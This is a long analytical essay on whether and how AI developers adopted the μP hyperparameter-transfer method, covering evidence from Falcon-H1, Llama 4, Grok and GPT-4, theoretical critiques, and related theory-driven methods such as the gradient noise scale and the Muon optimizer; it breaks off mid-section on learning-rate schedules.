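The largest model in this section whose developer explicitly credits μP comes from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. *Falcon-H1* (2025) covers models from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters, the largest trained on about 18 trillion tokens. Each block runs attention and a state-space layer side by side, and TII adapted μP to this design. According to an NVIDIA developer post, TII also went beyond classical μP by tuning the multipliers themselves, so that each component trains at a suitable intensity. *Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Falcon-H1 team tuned 12 multipliers on the weights, 16 on the learning rates and 7 on weight decay. The team could use μP to transfer these 35 values to a larger model, but had to find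 them by experiment first.

For its earlier models, described in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), TII tried a range of learning rates during warm-up, the short opening phase in which the rate rises, and kept the one with the lowest loss at the end of that phase. Blake and colleagues cite that paper as an example of work in which researchers had practical problems with μP. Within two years TII was using a version of μP for its main models.

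TII may already be moving on from μP. Velikanov and colleagues, of TII's Falcon team, propose that the network learn its weight multipliers during training. They argue that weight decay and gradient noise together fix the size of each weight matrix at a value set by the hyperparameters, regardless of what size would suit the data. Learned multipliers remove this constraint. In their experiments, the method outperformed a well-tuned μP baseline and removed the need to tune the multipliers on weights and weight decay, though tuning the learning rates still mattered. But a developer can't force learned multipliers to follow μP's width rules, so how they behave in larger models is an open question. TII has since combined them with the Muon optimizer in *Falcon-H1-Tiny*, a family of models with about 90 million parameters.

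Meta may have used something similar to μP at a much larger scale. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) introduces MetaP, a technique for setting each layer's learning rate and initialization scale. Meta found that these settings transferred well across different batch sizes, widths, depths and numbers of training tokens. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active per token. Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time, has nearly two trillion, of which 288 billion are active.

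The name MetaP and the separate settings for each layer suggest that the method descends from μP. But Meta doesn't mention μP or give any scaling rules, and a set of fitted laws, one for each kind of layer, would fit its description equally well. MetaP must also include something besides μP, because it transfers hyperparameters across batch size and training tokens, which the theory of μP doesn't predict. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later survey by other writers, also presents MetaP only as something Meta reports. Llama 4 is therefore not a confirmed use of μP, but it does show that a leading developer wanted hyperparameter transfer enough to build its own method.

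Researchers were still using μP in October 2026. *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies "μP-style hyperparameter transfer" to models of 200 million to 3 billion parameters, some of which read text as raw bytes. It scales the learning rates from a reference width of 768, with a further correction for batch size, and trains the models with both Muon and AdamW. These are research models and are far smaller than commercial ones.

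### How much of μP counts as using it

Most of these developers changed the method. MiniCPM's developers dropped a rule, Apple simplified the whole scheme, TII customized it, and the byte-model researchers call their version only "μP-style". They were probably right to adapt it, because some of the rules matter much more than others in experiments. But the changes make "uses μP" a loose description, and who counts as an adopter depends on how many of the rules a developer must follow.

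A learning rate that falls with width does not by itself show that a developer used μP. Meta's earlier Llama 3 models used a single learning rate that fell as width grew, which matches μP's rule for hidden weights, yet Blake and colleagues used this recipe as their standard parametrization (SP) baseline. If every such learning rate counted as μP, the method would appear to be in use almost everywhere, including in models whose developers had never heard of it.

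Researchers who work on μP are cautious about saying who has used it. When Lingle listed earlier projects in 2024, he wrote only that several "may have applied" it. He also noted that such projects can't show whether the best hyperparameters transfer, because testing this would require extensive sweeps at full size. A successful model therefore shows only that the transferred settings were good enough, since better ones may have been available.

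### Grok, GPT-4 and the authors' employers

Outsiders have looked for signs of μP in models whose developers say little about them. Blake and colleagues mention two in a footnote and describe them only as indications. The code that xAI published for its Grok model in 2024 contains multipliers of a kind that suggests μP. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 lists *Tensor Programs V* in its references, although the text never cites it.

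The Grok code is the better evidence because the multipliers are part of the model. But we can't identify the method from them, because a single model has only one width. At that width, any combination of multipliers, initial variances and learning rates could have come from μP, a fitted law or manual tuning. A μP model at its base width is identical to an SP model. Code for running a finished model also doesn't need the learning rates, which account for much of the difference between μP and SP.

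Even the learning rates of a whole model family might not show whether its developer used μP. The main Cerebras-GPT models use standard parametrization, with learning rates that Dey and colleagues took from earlier practice. From the smallest of these models to the largest, the width increases by a factor of 6.7 and the learning rate falls by a factor of 5. μP would lower the rate for hidden weights by a similar factor, 6.7. To tell the two parametrizations apart, an outsider would need the rates for individual layers at several widths, for example to see whether the embedding rate stays constant while the hidden rate falls.

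The GPT-4 report's reference to the μTransfer paper is harder to interpret, because it appears in the bibliography but isn't cited in the text. OpenAI may have deleted a passage that cited the paper, perhaps to keep the training method secret, since the published report doesn't describe it. The reference may also be a stray entry. Even a deleted passage could have mentioned μTransfer as related work, or as a method OpenAI had tried and rejected. The uncited reference makes it somewhat more likely that OpenAI used μP for GPT-4, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

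OpenAI employees helped to develop the method, which is some further evidence that the company uses it. *Tensor Programs V* had several co-authors at OpenAI, including Jakub Pachocki, who became the company's chief scientist in 2024. By the time the paper appeared in March 2022, a year before the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's staff had helped test the method on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The results were promising, but the tuned model diverged in 16-bit precision, which gave OpenAI a reason to hesitate to use the method.

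xAI has a similar connection. Greg Yang, who led the Tensor Programs series at Microsoft, left in 2023 to help found the company. It would be surprising if he had not at least proposed μP there, and his presence makes the multipliers in the code easier to explain. Taken together, these two facts make it fairly likely that xAI used μP or something close to it for the Grok model whose code it published. The case for GPT-4 is weaker, because it has no trace in the model itself to support it. In neither case does the evidence extend to later models, since a company can change its training recipe with every generation.

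Connections like these can show that a company knew about a method, but large developers test many methods and keep only some. *The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization*, published by EleutherAI and Cerebras, lists GPT-3, LLaMA, Gopher, Chinchilla and Turing-NLG as trained in SP rather than μP, with learning rates that their developers found by expensive manual tuning. Most of these models predate the 2022 μP paper or appeared at about the same time, but LLaMA came out a year later, so publication alone did not make everyone switch. The guide is meant to lower the barriers to adoption and includes a small working implementation, so even supporters thought that μP was harder to adopt than it should be.

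Several frontier laboratories are also rumoured to use μP at scales far beyond any published test. These rumours are weak evidence, because the people repeating them may all have heard them from one source, and some may have inferred them from the GPT-4 reference list. They also rarely specify whether a laboratory follows the full set of rules or only lowers its learning rate with width. First-hand accounts would be better evidence. The safety researcher Lawrence Chan has reported what engineers told him, but his report bears more on whether they needed the theory than on whether they used μP.

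### Developers that fit curves instead

Other developers set their hyperparameters with fitted laws. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek found the best learning rate and batch size at several small compute budgets, fitted a formula to each hyperparameter, and extrapolated to the budgets of its full DeepSeek LLM models. StepFun, another Chinese developer, published formulas in 2025 that predict the best learning rate from the number of parameters and training tokens. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's comparison, a fitted law beat μTransfer.

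These companies show that not all serious developers use μP. But their publications have the same limitation as the evidence for adoption, because a law published with one model doesn't show how the company trained the next.

The two approaches also overlap. MiniCPM, Apple and IBM all used μP's rules for width and fitted a curve for something the theory doesn't cover, such as batch size or training length. A developer that publishes a fitted law may also use some of μP's width rules in the models it fits the law to, even if it only lowers the learning rate for wider layers.

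### The largest models of 2026

The developers of the largest commercial models do not publish enough to show which parametrization they use. Among models with documented recipes, Falcon-H1 used a customized version of μP in models of up to 34 billion parameters. Controlled tests have used smaller models. In October 2026, *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* still gave 6.7 billion parameters as the largest size at which researchers had validated μP for ordinary transformers, and 10 billion as the largest at which they had studied it empirically. Llama 4 Behemoth has about 200 times as many parameters as the larger of these sizes, though it uses only about 30 times as many for each token.

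Llama 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, and there is less public evidence of μTransfer being used for such models than for dense ones. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* describes its use as extensive in dense models but experimental in mixture-of-experts models. IBM's two small mixture-of-experts Granite models are among the few documented cases, and the larger has 3.3 billion parameters.

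A company that says nothing about μP may be protecting an advantage, or may consider the method too ordinary to mention. It may have tried μP and gone back to fitted laws, or, like Meta, developed its own method that borrows from μP to an unknown degree. Outsiders can't tell which from a finished model. This matters for the speed-up argument because a laboratory that relies on μP to set the learning rate of a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars has benefited from the theory far more than one that tested μP and rejected it.

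## Whether the theory was needed for the gain

People who call μP a product of theory may mean that the theory came before the method, that it explains why the method works, or that nobody would soon have found the method without it. The speed-up argument depends on the last claim. If engineers would have found similar scaling rules by experiment a year later, the theorists brought the gain forward by only a year. The other two claims are easier to check and provide indirect evidence about the last. For example, if the theory came first but misdescribes training, experiments may have contributed more to the method than that order suggests.

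### The lineage of μP

The theory clearly came before practical use of the full set of rules. Yang and Hu derived μP in 2020, μTransfer followed in 2022, and developers' documented uses came later. Practitioners already knew part of the rules, since OpenAI lowered the learning rate for its larger GPT-3 models, but they had found such values by manual tuning.

The mathematics goes back to the mid-1990s, when Radford Neal studied networks with one hidden layer and random weights. He showed that as such a network gets wider, it becomes a Gaussian process, which means that its outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Around 2016, researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, asked what happens to a signal as it passes through many random layers. Poole and colleagues, and then Schoenholz and colleagues, found that in a very wide network the answer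 follows a simple recursion. If q is the typical squared size of the values that arrive at the units of a layer, the next layer has

q′ = σ_w²·E[φ(√q·z)²] + σ_b²

where φ is the activation function, z is a standard normal variable, σ_w²/n is the variance of the initial weights and σ_b² that of the biases. ReLU sets half of the values to zero and so halves the average square. Without biases, the signal therefore keeps its size when σ_w² is 2. Kaiming He and colleagues had reached the same initialization rule in 2015 by a shorter calculation, so on this point the theory confirmed what practitioners already did.

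All of this describes networks before training. Around 2018, theorists extended the infinite-width approach to training and arrived at two limits. One was the neural tangent kernel limit, in which the network's internal representation does not change during training. The other was the mean-field limit, which four groups worked out at about the same time. Hidden units do change in that limit, but the theory covered only networks with one hidden layer, and for a few years it was unclear how to extend it to deeper ones.

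Geiger, Spigler and colleagues studied output scaling in deep networks in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), the year before Yang and Hu. They started from the neural tangent parametrization, which multiplies the output by 1/√n, and added an adjustable factor α that they varied over eleven orders of magnitude. The networks behaved like a fixed kernel when α was large and learned features when it was small, with the boundary at α of order 1/√n. At that boundary, the two factors together scale the output by 1/n, as in the mean-field parametrization and μP.

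Geiger and colleagues wanted to compare the two regimes, not to find a tuning method. Most of their experiments approximated gradient descent in continuous time, which has no learning rate to tune or transfer. They also had no strong reason to recommend feature learning, because their fully connected networks generally did better in the kernel regime and only their convolutional networks, an architecture for images, did better when they learned features.

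Lawrence Chan used to attribute μP to Greg Yang's genius, but he writes in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026) that he changed his mind after reading the older papers. Yang had collaborated with Schoenholz, and the Google Brain recursions are special cases of the master theorem in Tensor Programs. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues likewise credit both Geiger's team and Yang and Hu with extending the mean-field scaling to networks of any depth.

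Several groups were converging on the output scaling, so it would very probably exist without Yang. The Tensor Programs papers added a rule for every layer's learning rate, a procedure that works for almost any architecture, and the proposal to tune a small model and copy its settings. These additions are the part that matters for training efficiency, and they came from one group, led by Yang.

### Testing the assumption of alignment

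μP's learning rates rest on the claim that weight updates line up with the activations they multiply. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, separated this claim into parts. If a layer has weights W and receives activations z, training changes its output by

ΔW·z + W·Δz + ΔW·Δz

The two factors in each product may or may not be aligned. Yang and Hu assume that ΔW aligns with z in every layer after the first, and that the output layer's initial weights W align with the change Δz in the activations below. Because of the second assumption, μP starts with very small output weights, and Yang and Hu's theorem rules out feature learning in the standard parametrization (SP). Everett and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that SP can then learn features in the infinite-width limit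 if each layer has a suitable learning rate.

They measured alignment on a scale where 0.5 means the terms cancel as random numbers would and 1 means they add up fully. In transformers with 1.9 billion parameters trained with Adam, alignment in the feed-forward layers never went above 0.8. In the output layer, it peaked above 0.9 early in μP training, then fell to a moderate level for most of the run. They concluded that the earlier theory may be too conservative. But their measure combines the three products, so it can't show which of the two assumptions fails.

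Everett and colleagues then trained tens of thousands of transformers, with widths from 128 to 16,384, under four parametrizations. The table gives the losses of the largest models, which have 26.8 billion parameters and were trained with Adam. The parametrization names in the table refer only to initial variances and multipliers. Learning rates are chosen separately, so μP in the usual sense appears in the last two columns of its row.

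| | One learning rate for all layers | Theoretical scaling for each layer | Theoretical scaling and tuned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 2.625 | 2.576 | **2.572** |
| Neural tangent | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.630 | 2.633 |

The tuned constants are fixed ratios between the layers' learning rates. The team found these ratios at width 1,024 and reused them at every other width. The team swept the base learning rate separately at each size, so a bad base rate cannot explain the differences. SP outperformed μP by enough that an SP model with 15.3 billion parameters beat the μP model with 26.8 billion.

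Hyperparameters also transferred in parametrizations other than μP. With the scaling prescribed by theory and tuned constants, the best base learning rate in the standard parametrization (SP) changed with width n only as n^(−0.05), a drop of about a fifth over the 128-fold range. The exponent was −0.02 for the neural tangent parametrization and −0.06 for μP. Transfer was worse in the mean-field parametrization, where the exponent was 0.26. These results contradict the claim in *Tensor Programs V* that hyperparameters transfer across width only in μP.

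Everett and colleagues also cast doubt on the best-known demonstration of μP's advantage, the 2022 GPT-3 comparison. The μP model had a scaled learning rate for each layer and several constants tuned on the proxy, while the baseline had one learning rate and no such constants. They argue that a fair comparison would give both models per-layer learning rates and tuned constants, and in their experiments doing so reversed the result.

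But the learning rates that made SP outperform μP came from theory. They are constant for the embeddings and proportional to 1/n for the hidden and output layers, the same rates that μP prescribes for Adam. A developer who uses them in SP has adopted most of μP. The main omission is μP's smaller initial output weights, which made little difference in experiments by Lingle and by Kalra and Barkeshli. Everett and colleagues refute the claim that μP is unique, but they offer little support for doing without this kind of theory.

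The assumption of full alignment also predicted how the best learning rate changes with width better than the alignment measurements would suggest. The team derived a second set of learning rates by assuming that updates do not align at all. These rates gave slightly lower losses in some parametrizations, but the best base rate fell as width grew, with exponents between −0.58 and −0.69 in SP, μP and the neural tangent parametrization. With the rates derived from full alignment, the best base rate stayed nearly constant. Perhaps the short period of strong alignment early in training limits the learning rate, even though alignment is weaker for the rest of the run.

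The theory also correctly predicted where Adam's epsilon would cause the most trouble. Adam adds this small constant to the denominator of its step to avoid dividing by zero. Gradients shrink as a network gets wider, and once they are smaller than epsilon, epsilon dominates the denominator and the updates become too small. The calculation implied that this would affect the mean-field parametrization most, and it did. Removing epsilon from the formula solved the problem.

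Two features of the experiments limit how far their results apply to commercial training. Every main run lasted 50,000 steps with about 131,000 tokens per batch, or 6.6 billion tokens, so the largest model was trained on one token for every four parameters. Additional runs that used more data for larger models suggested that learning rates should fall faster with width than the theory prescribes. The main runs also used no weight decay, and adding it may change the explanation altogether.

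### What weight decay does later in training

Several teams had noticed that learning rates transfer well in μP only with one of the two common forms of weight decay. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, offer an explanation that gives μP a much smaller role. They look at relative changes, that is, at how large a change is compared with the thing that changes:

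relative change in a layer's output = alignment ratio × relative change in its weights

The alignment ratio measures how well the update lines up with the layer's inputs, relative to how well the existing weights do. At the start of training, the update lines up closely but the random weights do not, so the ratio grows like √n. The relative change in the weights must therefore shrink like 1/√n to keep the output's relative change constant, and μP's learning rates produce this scaling at initialization.

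As training proceeds, weight decay increasingly determines how large updates are relative to the weights. AdamW's standard implementation multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. The updates make the weights grow and the decay makes them shrink, until the two effects balance. At that point, the relative size of an update is proportional to √(ηλ), so it depends only on the product of the two settings.

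Suppose a developer makes a network 16 times wider, and μP divides the hidden learning rate η by 16. With standard weight decay, λ stays the same and the relative updates late in training are 4 times smaller, as μP's reasoning requires. With independent weight decay, λ is in effect 16 times larger, so the product ηλ and the relative updates do not change. Under μP's assumptions, the learning rate should transfer better with standard decay. But when Kosson and colleagues trained language models with up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, it transferred well with independent decay and poorly with standard decay.

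The measured alignment ratio depended on width at first, as μP assumes, but soon fell to about one at every width. From then on, wide and narrow networks needed relative updates of the same size, which independent weight decay produced.

The fall in alignment seems to come from large batches. When a layer with n inputs is updated on a batch of B examples, the output for each example changes because of the other examples as well as the example itself. If the gradients are uncorrelated, each of the other examples has an effect about √n times weaker than the example's own, but their random sum is about √B times larger than a single one. Their combined effect is therefore about √(B/n) times the example's own, or about 23 times with a million tokens per batch and 2,048 inputs. Early in training, the gradients of different examples are strongly correlated, so alignment is high despite the large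 batch. This may be why Yang, Simon and Bernstein found that updates from large batches still lined up well in their small networks.

On this account, the main practical benefit of μP's learning rates in long runs is a slower start. In a simplified model with a constant learning rate, the relative updates of a network with μP and independent decay, compared with those of a network without μP's scaling, are smaller by the factor

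s = 1/√(1 + (m² − 1)·(1 − ηλ)^(2t))

where t is the number of steps and m is how many times wider the network is than the one used for tuning. For m = 16, η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, the factor starts at 1/16, reaches one half after about 5,600 steps and then approaches one. (Kosson and colleagues found that the real effect wears off sooner.) It acts like a learning rate warm-up.

If that is all μP does, a better warm-up should be able to replace it. The team removed μP's scaling and tried linear warm-ups over 10 and 50 percent of training, but neither transferred as well as μP. Adding an exponential warm-up gave good transfer, though it could require tuning and was somewhat less stable at high learning rates.

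Supporters of μP could reply that the successful warm-ups start at 1/m, the same factor by which μP lowers the learning rate, so they use μP's width rule, even if only for a while. They could also point out that Kosson and colleagues call μP with independent decay a perfectly valid and practical choice. Kosson and colleagues also tested only AdamW in detail and expect that optimizers such as Muon could behave quite differently.

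Researchers also disagree about what weight decay contributes. Wang and Aitchison, who had studied the same question earlier in 2025, treat the weights as a moving average of past updates. The product ηλ determines how far back this average reaches, and they argue that the average should reach equally far back in small and large models. They therefore also recommend keeping the product constant, but for a different reason. Kosson and colleagues object that later updates depend on earlier ones, so the final weights are not simply an average over the data. In Kalra and Barkeshli's runs with growing amounts of data, transfer was more robust without weight decay.

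Transfer without weight decay does not necessarily contradict Kosson and colleagues' explanation. They point out that without weight decay the weights keep growing, roughly in proportion to the learning rate, until the relative updates no longer depend much on it. Everett and colleagues' experiments may also have stayed closer to μP's assumptions, because by the batch-size formula, interference in their widest model would be only about three times as large as an example's own effect.

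μP's theory thus explains the start of training well, and it predicted useful learning rates for Adam. It explains much less about why those rates remain good for the rest of a long run. Simon and colleagues are optimistic about deep learning theory, but they concede that the theory behind μP describes a limit and does not fully account for the method's success in practice. They name three studies that try to close the gap, including those by Hayou and by Ghosh and colleagues. All of them appeared at least two years after μTransfer, so developers were using the method before anyone could say why it worked as well as it did.

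### Other routes to the same rules

In an April 2026 review of the paper by Simon and colleagues, Chan described hyperparameter scaling as the notable exception in a field with few practical results, and added that one could derive such rules empirically or from simple toy models. Based on his conversations with deep learning engineers, he also thought this kind of theory had not been useful in practice for language models.

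A few days later, he partly took this back in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He credits mean-field theory and Tensor Programs with cumulative progress and with predictions that experiments have confirmed, and he plans to recommend them to mathematically inclined newcomers. He changed his mind more about the quality of this work than about whether it was needed. He does not retract his report of what the engineers told him, and he repeats that a toy model is enough to rederive μP. In the comments, he calls μP the main or only concrete application of deep learning theory.

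The engineers' testimony is hard to weigh. Chan doesn't say how many he spoke to or where they worked, and Apple, IBM and TII have all documented using versions of μP. Some engineers may also lower the learning rate for wider models without thinking of this as theory. His claim about other ways to derive the rules is easier to examine.

A page of algebra on the linear network with one hidden layer in *Tensor Programs V* is enough to show that layers need different learning rates under standard parametrization (SP). Someone who had never heard of Tensor Programs could have written it down, though a derivation is much easier to find when you know the answer. Practitioners had been counting terms in this way since at least 2010, when Glorot and Bengio used the method to choose initial weights. But those calculations treated weights and gradients as independent, which is only true before training,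 and a decade passed before Yang and Hu published a full set of rules that also covered the updates. Few people needed such rules until developers began to train very large models around 2019, however, so the delay is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems.

Fitted hyperparameter laws like those of DeepSeek and StepFun need no theory of width, and Zhou and colleagues fitted one that gave better results than μTransfer. Older practice also came close to μP's rule for hidden layers, as the learning rates of the main Cerebras-GPT models show.

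But a law fitted for a single learning rate can't show that different layers need different rates. Everett and colleagues warn that this mismatch may go unnoticed in small models and do harm only beyond some width, which is dangerous when a developer can afford only one run. In their largest SP models, switching from a single learning rate to theoretical per-layer scaling lowered the loss from 2.625 to 2.576. Assuming a scaling exponent of 0.05, that is equivalent to using about 1.5 times as much compute, though the conversion is rough for models trained on so little data. Zhou and colleagues found almost no benefit from separate rates in a newer architecture that normalizes queries and keys. The theory may therefore have added more for the transformers of 2022 than for those of 2026.

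Adafactor appeared in 2018, four years before μTransfer. It scales each update by the size of the existing weights. Everett and colleagues observe that this parameter scaling lets the optimizer alone do much of what the theory does by choosing learning rates. When they added it to Adam and used one learning rate for all layers, their largest models reached a loss of 2.580 in the standard parametrization, 2.574 in μP and 2.570 in the neural tangent parametrization. The best result with ordinary Adam was 2.572, which required both theoretical scaling and tuned constants.

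This is the best evidence that developers could have had most of the gain without the theory, and it fits the earlier experience with Google's T5 models. But the transfer was less exact. The best base learning rate scaled as width to a power between −0.29 and 0.05, depending on the parametrization and the constants. At −0.29, it would fall by a factor of four over a 128-fold increase in width. Most developers of language models also stayed with AdamW even though a good substitute existed.

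### How long the delay would have been

Nobody has measured how much later these gains would have come without μP, and the dates of the alternatives give only a rough idea. DeepSeek published its fitted laws about two years after μTransfer. Large developers may have had private versions earlier, since they had the compute to fit them and a strong reason to try. But the alternatives appeared after μP, and some of them might have come later without it. Everett and colleagues and Kosson and colleagues both started from μP and corrected it, so their simpler recipes are poor evidence of what engineers would have found on their own.

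Without the theory, most of the saving on a single training run would probably have arrived one to two years later, through fitted laws and lower learning rates for wider models. The delay could have been only a few months if private methods were already good by 2022. The rules for individual layers and for new optimizers might have taken three to five years, because they are harder to find by fitting curves. If another theorist had completed the work of Geiger and colleagues soon after 2020, even these rules might have come within a year or two. These figures are guesses, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

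A delay in developing μP would have delayed AI capabilities by much less. Until a substitute arrived, a developer without μP would have had to spend more for the same result. Epoch AI found that the cost of a frontier training run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, the developer would have been about two and a half months behind if μP reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2. The lag would have been 12 days for a factor of 1.03 and nine and a half months for a factor of 2, the top of the range for a single run.

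## Other theories of training that did or did not change practice

μP is famous because it worked, so it says little about how often theory leads to a training gain. The fourth premise of the speed-up argument claims that this happens often enough to expect more gains, and checking it requires other cases, including theories that developers never used. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning and that its methods still come largely from trial and error. They list only a few practical gains so far: empirical scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer, some optimizers, and methods for data attribution, which estimate how individual training examples affected a model.

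### The gradient noise scale

A larger batch lets more chips work on each training step, so the run finishes sooner, but beyond some size the extra examples add little and waste compute. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei derived a formula for that size.

Let G be the gradient over all the data, Σ the covariance of the gradients of single examples, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the covariance by B. One step of SGD with learning rate η then changes the loss, on average, by about

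−η·|G|² + ½·η²·(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is progress. The second is the loss from overshooting, and the part of it that comes from noise shrinks as the batch grows. With the best η for each batch size, the progress per step is

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

A batch the size of the gradient noise scale, B_noise, makes half the maximum progress per step. A batch ten times larger makes 91 percent of the maximum, so ten times the compute gives less than twice the progress. A batch a tenth the size of the noise scale makes 9 percent, and doubling that batch raises this to 17 percent, so progress nearly doubles with the compute.

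Computing H takes too much work for a large network, so the team mostly measured a simpler quantity, tr(Σ)/|G|². It equals B_noise only if the loss curves equally in every direction, an assumption they call unrealistic. They compared it with the largest efficient batch in tasks ranging from digit recognition to the video game Dota 2. Useful batch sizes varied from 20 to over 10 million. The simpler quantity usually had the right order of magnitude, but it was much too low for two image-generating models.

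Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, note that the GPT-3 report mentions the noise scale, and they infer that developers adopted it. They doubted that it suited language models, because its derivation assumes SGD and most developers use Adam. To measure the critical batch size directly, they took checkpoints of two open models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and continued training from each with several batch sizes. They took the critical size to be the largest batch whose loss after 2 billion tokens was within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

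McCandlish and colleagues correctly predicted that the useful batch size would grow during training, though their formula held up less well. Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly lower loss in 43 percent fewer steps by starting with a small batch and doubling it twice. They used their own measurements, not the noise scale, to decide when to double it.

Fitted laws have also partly replaced the formula. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of data and hardly depends on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used such a law, in which the critical batch size is proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47. The law gives about 0.4 million tokens per batch for a run of 1 billion tokens and 4.1 million for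 a run of 152 billion.

The noise scale is still useful for forecasting. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) used it to predict that the critical batch grows as the sixth root of training compute, or by a factor of 2.2 when compute grows a hundredfold. If data grows as the square root of compute, the fitted law gives a factor of about 3 for the same increase.

Theory has also corrected the formula. Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, derived new versions for optimizers other than SGD. For an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, the noise scale becomes

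(‖σ‖₁ / ‖G‖₁)²

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry across examples and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. Adjusting the batch size with the new formulas cut the number of steps by up to 66 percent without raising the validation loss. However, the language model in these tests had only 160 million parameters.

Knowing the critical batch size does not give the learning rate to use with it. A theoretical argument implies that Adam's learning rate should grow as the square root of the batch size. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, followed this rule while raising the batch size from 1 to 24 million tokens, and the loss curve bent visibly at the later increases. In other internal runs, an exponent of 0.53, close to the theoretical 0.5, gave smoother transitions. Over a 24-fold increase in batch size, the larger exponent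 raises the learning rate by a factor of 5.4 instead of 4.9.

Larger batches also don't lower the compute needed to reach a given loss, because training takes fewer steps but each step processes more tokens. They do shorten training and let a developer use more chips at once, which matters to a company in a race. Experiments would very probably have found this benefit without the theory. McCandlish and colleagues mention a large empirical study of batch sizes that another team did in parallel with theirs.

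### Muon and steepest descent

Muon is an optimizer for the weight matrices in a network's hidden layers. It averages recent gradients into a matrix G, which factors into UΣVᵀ. U and V contain perpendicular directions, and the singular values in Σ measure how strongly G acts along each of them. Muon replaces every singular value with one and updates the weights by −η·UVᵀ, where η is the learning rate. If the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1, SGD with momentum moves the weights a hundred times further along the strongest direction than along the weakest, while Muon moves them equally far along all three.

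Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, explain this kind of update as steepest descent, which means choosing the update that lowers the loss fastest for a given size of step. The result depends on how one measures size:

- With ordinary Euclidean length, steepest descent follows the gradient, as SGD does.
- If size means the largest change in any single weight, it follows the sign of each gradient entry, as Adam does without its running averages.
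- With the spectral norm, it gives −UVᵀ.

They justify the spectral norm with a bound. For a linear model with squared error and inputs of a standard size, an update ΔW raises the loss by at most

⟨G, ΔW⟩ + ½·(fan-in/fan-out)·‖ΔW‖²

where ⟨G, ΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. (A negative value means that the loss falls.) Minimizing this expression gives an update in the direction −UVᵀ. Extending the argument to deep networks takes more advanced mathematics.

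Theory came before the method in this case, though by a winding route. In 2015, Carlson and colleagues proposed steepest descent under the spectral norm for training neural networks, but few people took it up. Shampoo followed in 2018, derived from the theory of convex optimization, in which the loss has no misleading local minima. Bernstein and Newhouse showed in September 2024 that Shampoo reduces to −UVᵀ if one switches off its accumulation of past gradients. They also described a fast way to approximate that matrix without factoring G, by repeating

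X ← 1.5·X − 0.5·XXᵀX

Each round pushes every singular value towards one, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. They later learned that mathematicians had known the method since about 1970.

Keller Jordan introduced Muon later that autumn, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Bernstein and Newhouse thank him in their paper for conversations, and both are co-authors of Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), *Muon*. The theory therefore provided the update and a fast way to compute it, and the contest showed that the combination worked. An engineer might have found the same method by simplifying Shampoo, but the nine years that passed after Carlson's proposal suggest that this step was not obvious.

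Jordan and colleagues claim that Muon improves sample efficiency by over 30 percent, so it needs at least 23 percent less data for the same result. They also report on their project page that it improved the speed record for matching a small GPT-2 model by a factor of 1.35. In later tests on larger models, including those of Qiu and colleagues, its advantage over AdamW ranged from 1.1 to 2 times.

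Developers have used Muon at a much larger scale than in those tests. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025), which has about a trillion parameters, with a modified version called MuonClip. Z.ai used Muon for most of the weights in GLM-4.5 (2025), which has 355 billion parameters. *Byte Language Models* (2026) used it for much smaller research models. Muon works for the large models, but we don't know how much compute it saved because nobody trained the same models with AdamW.

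Muon and μP are also not fully independent evidence. Bernstein co-wrote the spectral condition, which measures updates with the same norm as Muon. In *Extending μP*, Gupta, Ngom and colleagues (2026) used that condition to derive a learning rate for Muon's hidden layers that stays constant as width changes. Because the two successes come from overlapping groups of people and closely related mathematics, they are weaker evidence about deep learning theory in general than two unrelated successes would be.

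### Learning-rate schedules

Theorists long recommended learning-rate schedules that practitioners did not use. Classical results for convex problems favoured either a constant rate, with the weights averaged over all steps, or a rate that falls slowly, as one over the square root of the step number. Practitioners usually lowered the rate almost to zero by the end of training and kept the final weights.

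Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *When, Why and How Much?*, narrowed this gap by analysing the final weights directly. For a run of T steps, their worst-case analysis favours a learning rate at step t proportional to

1 − t/T

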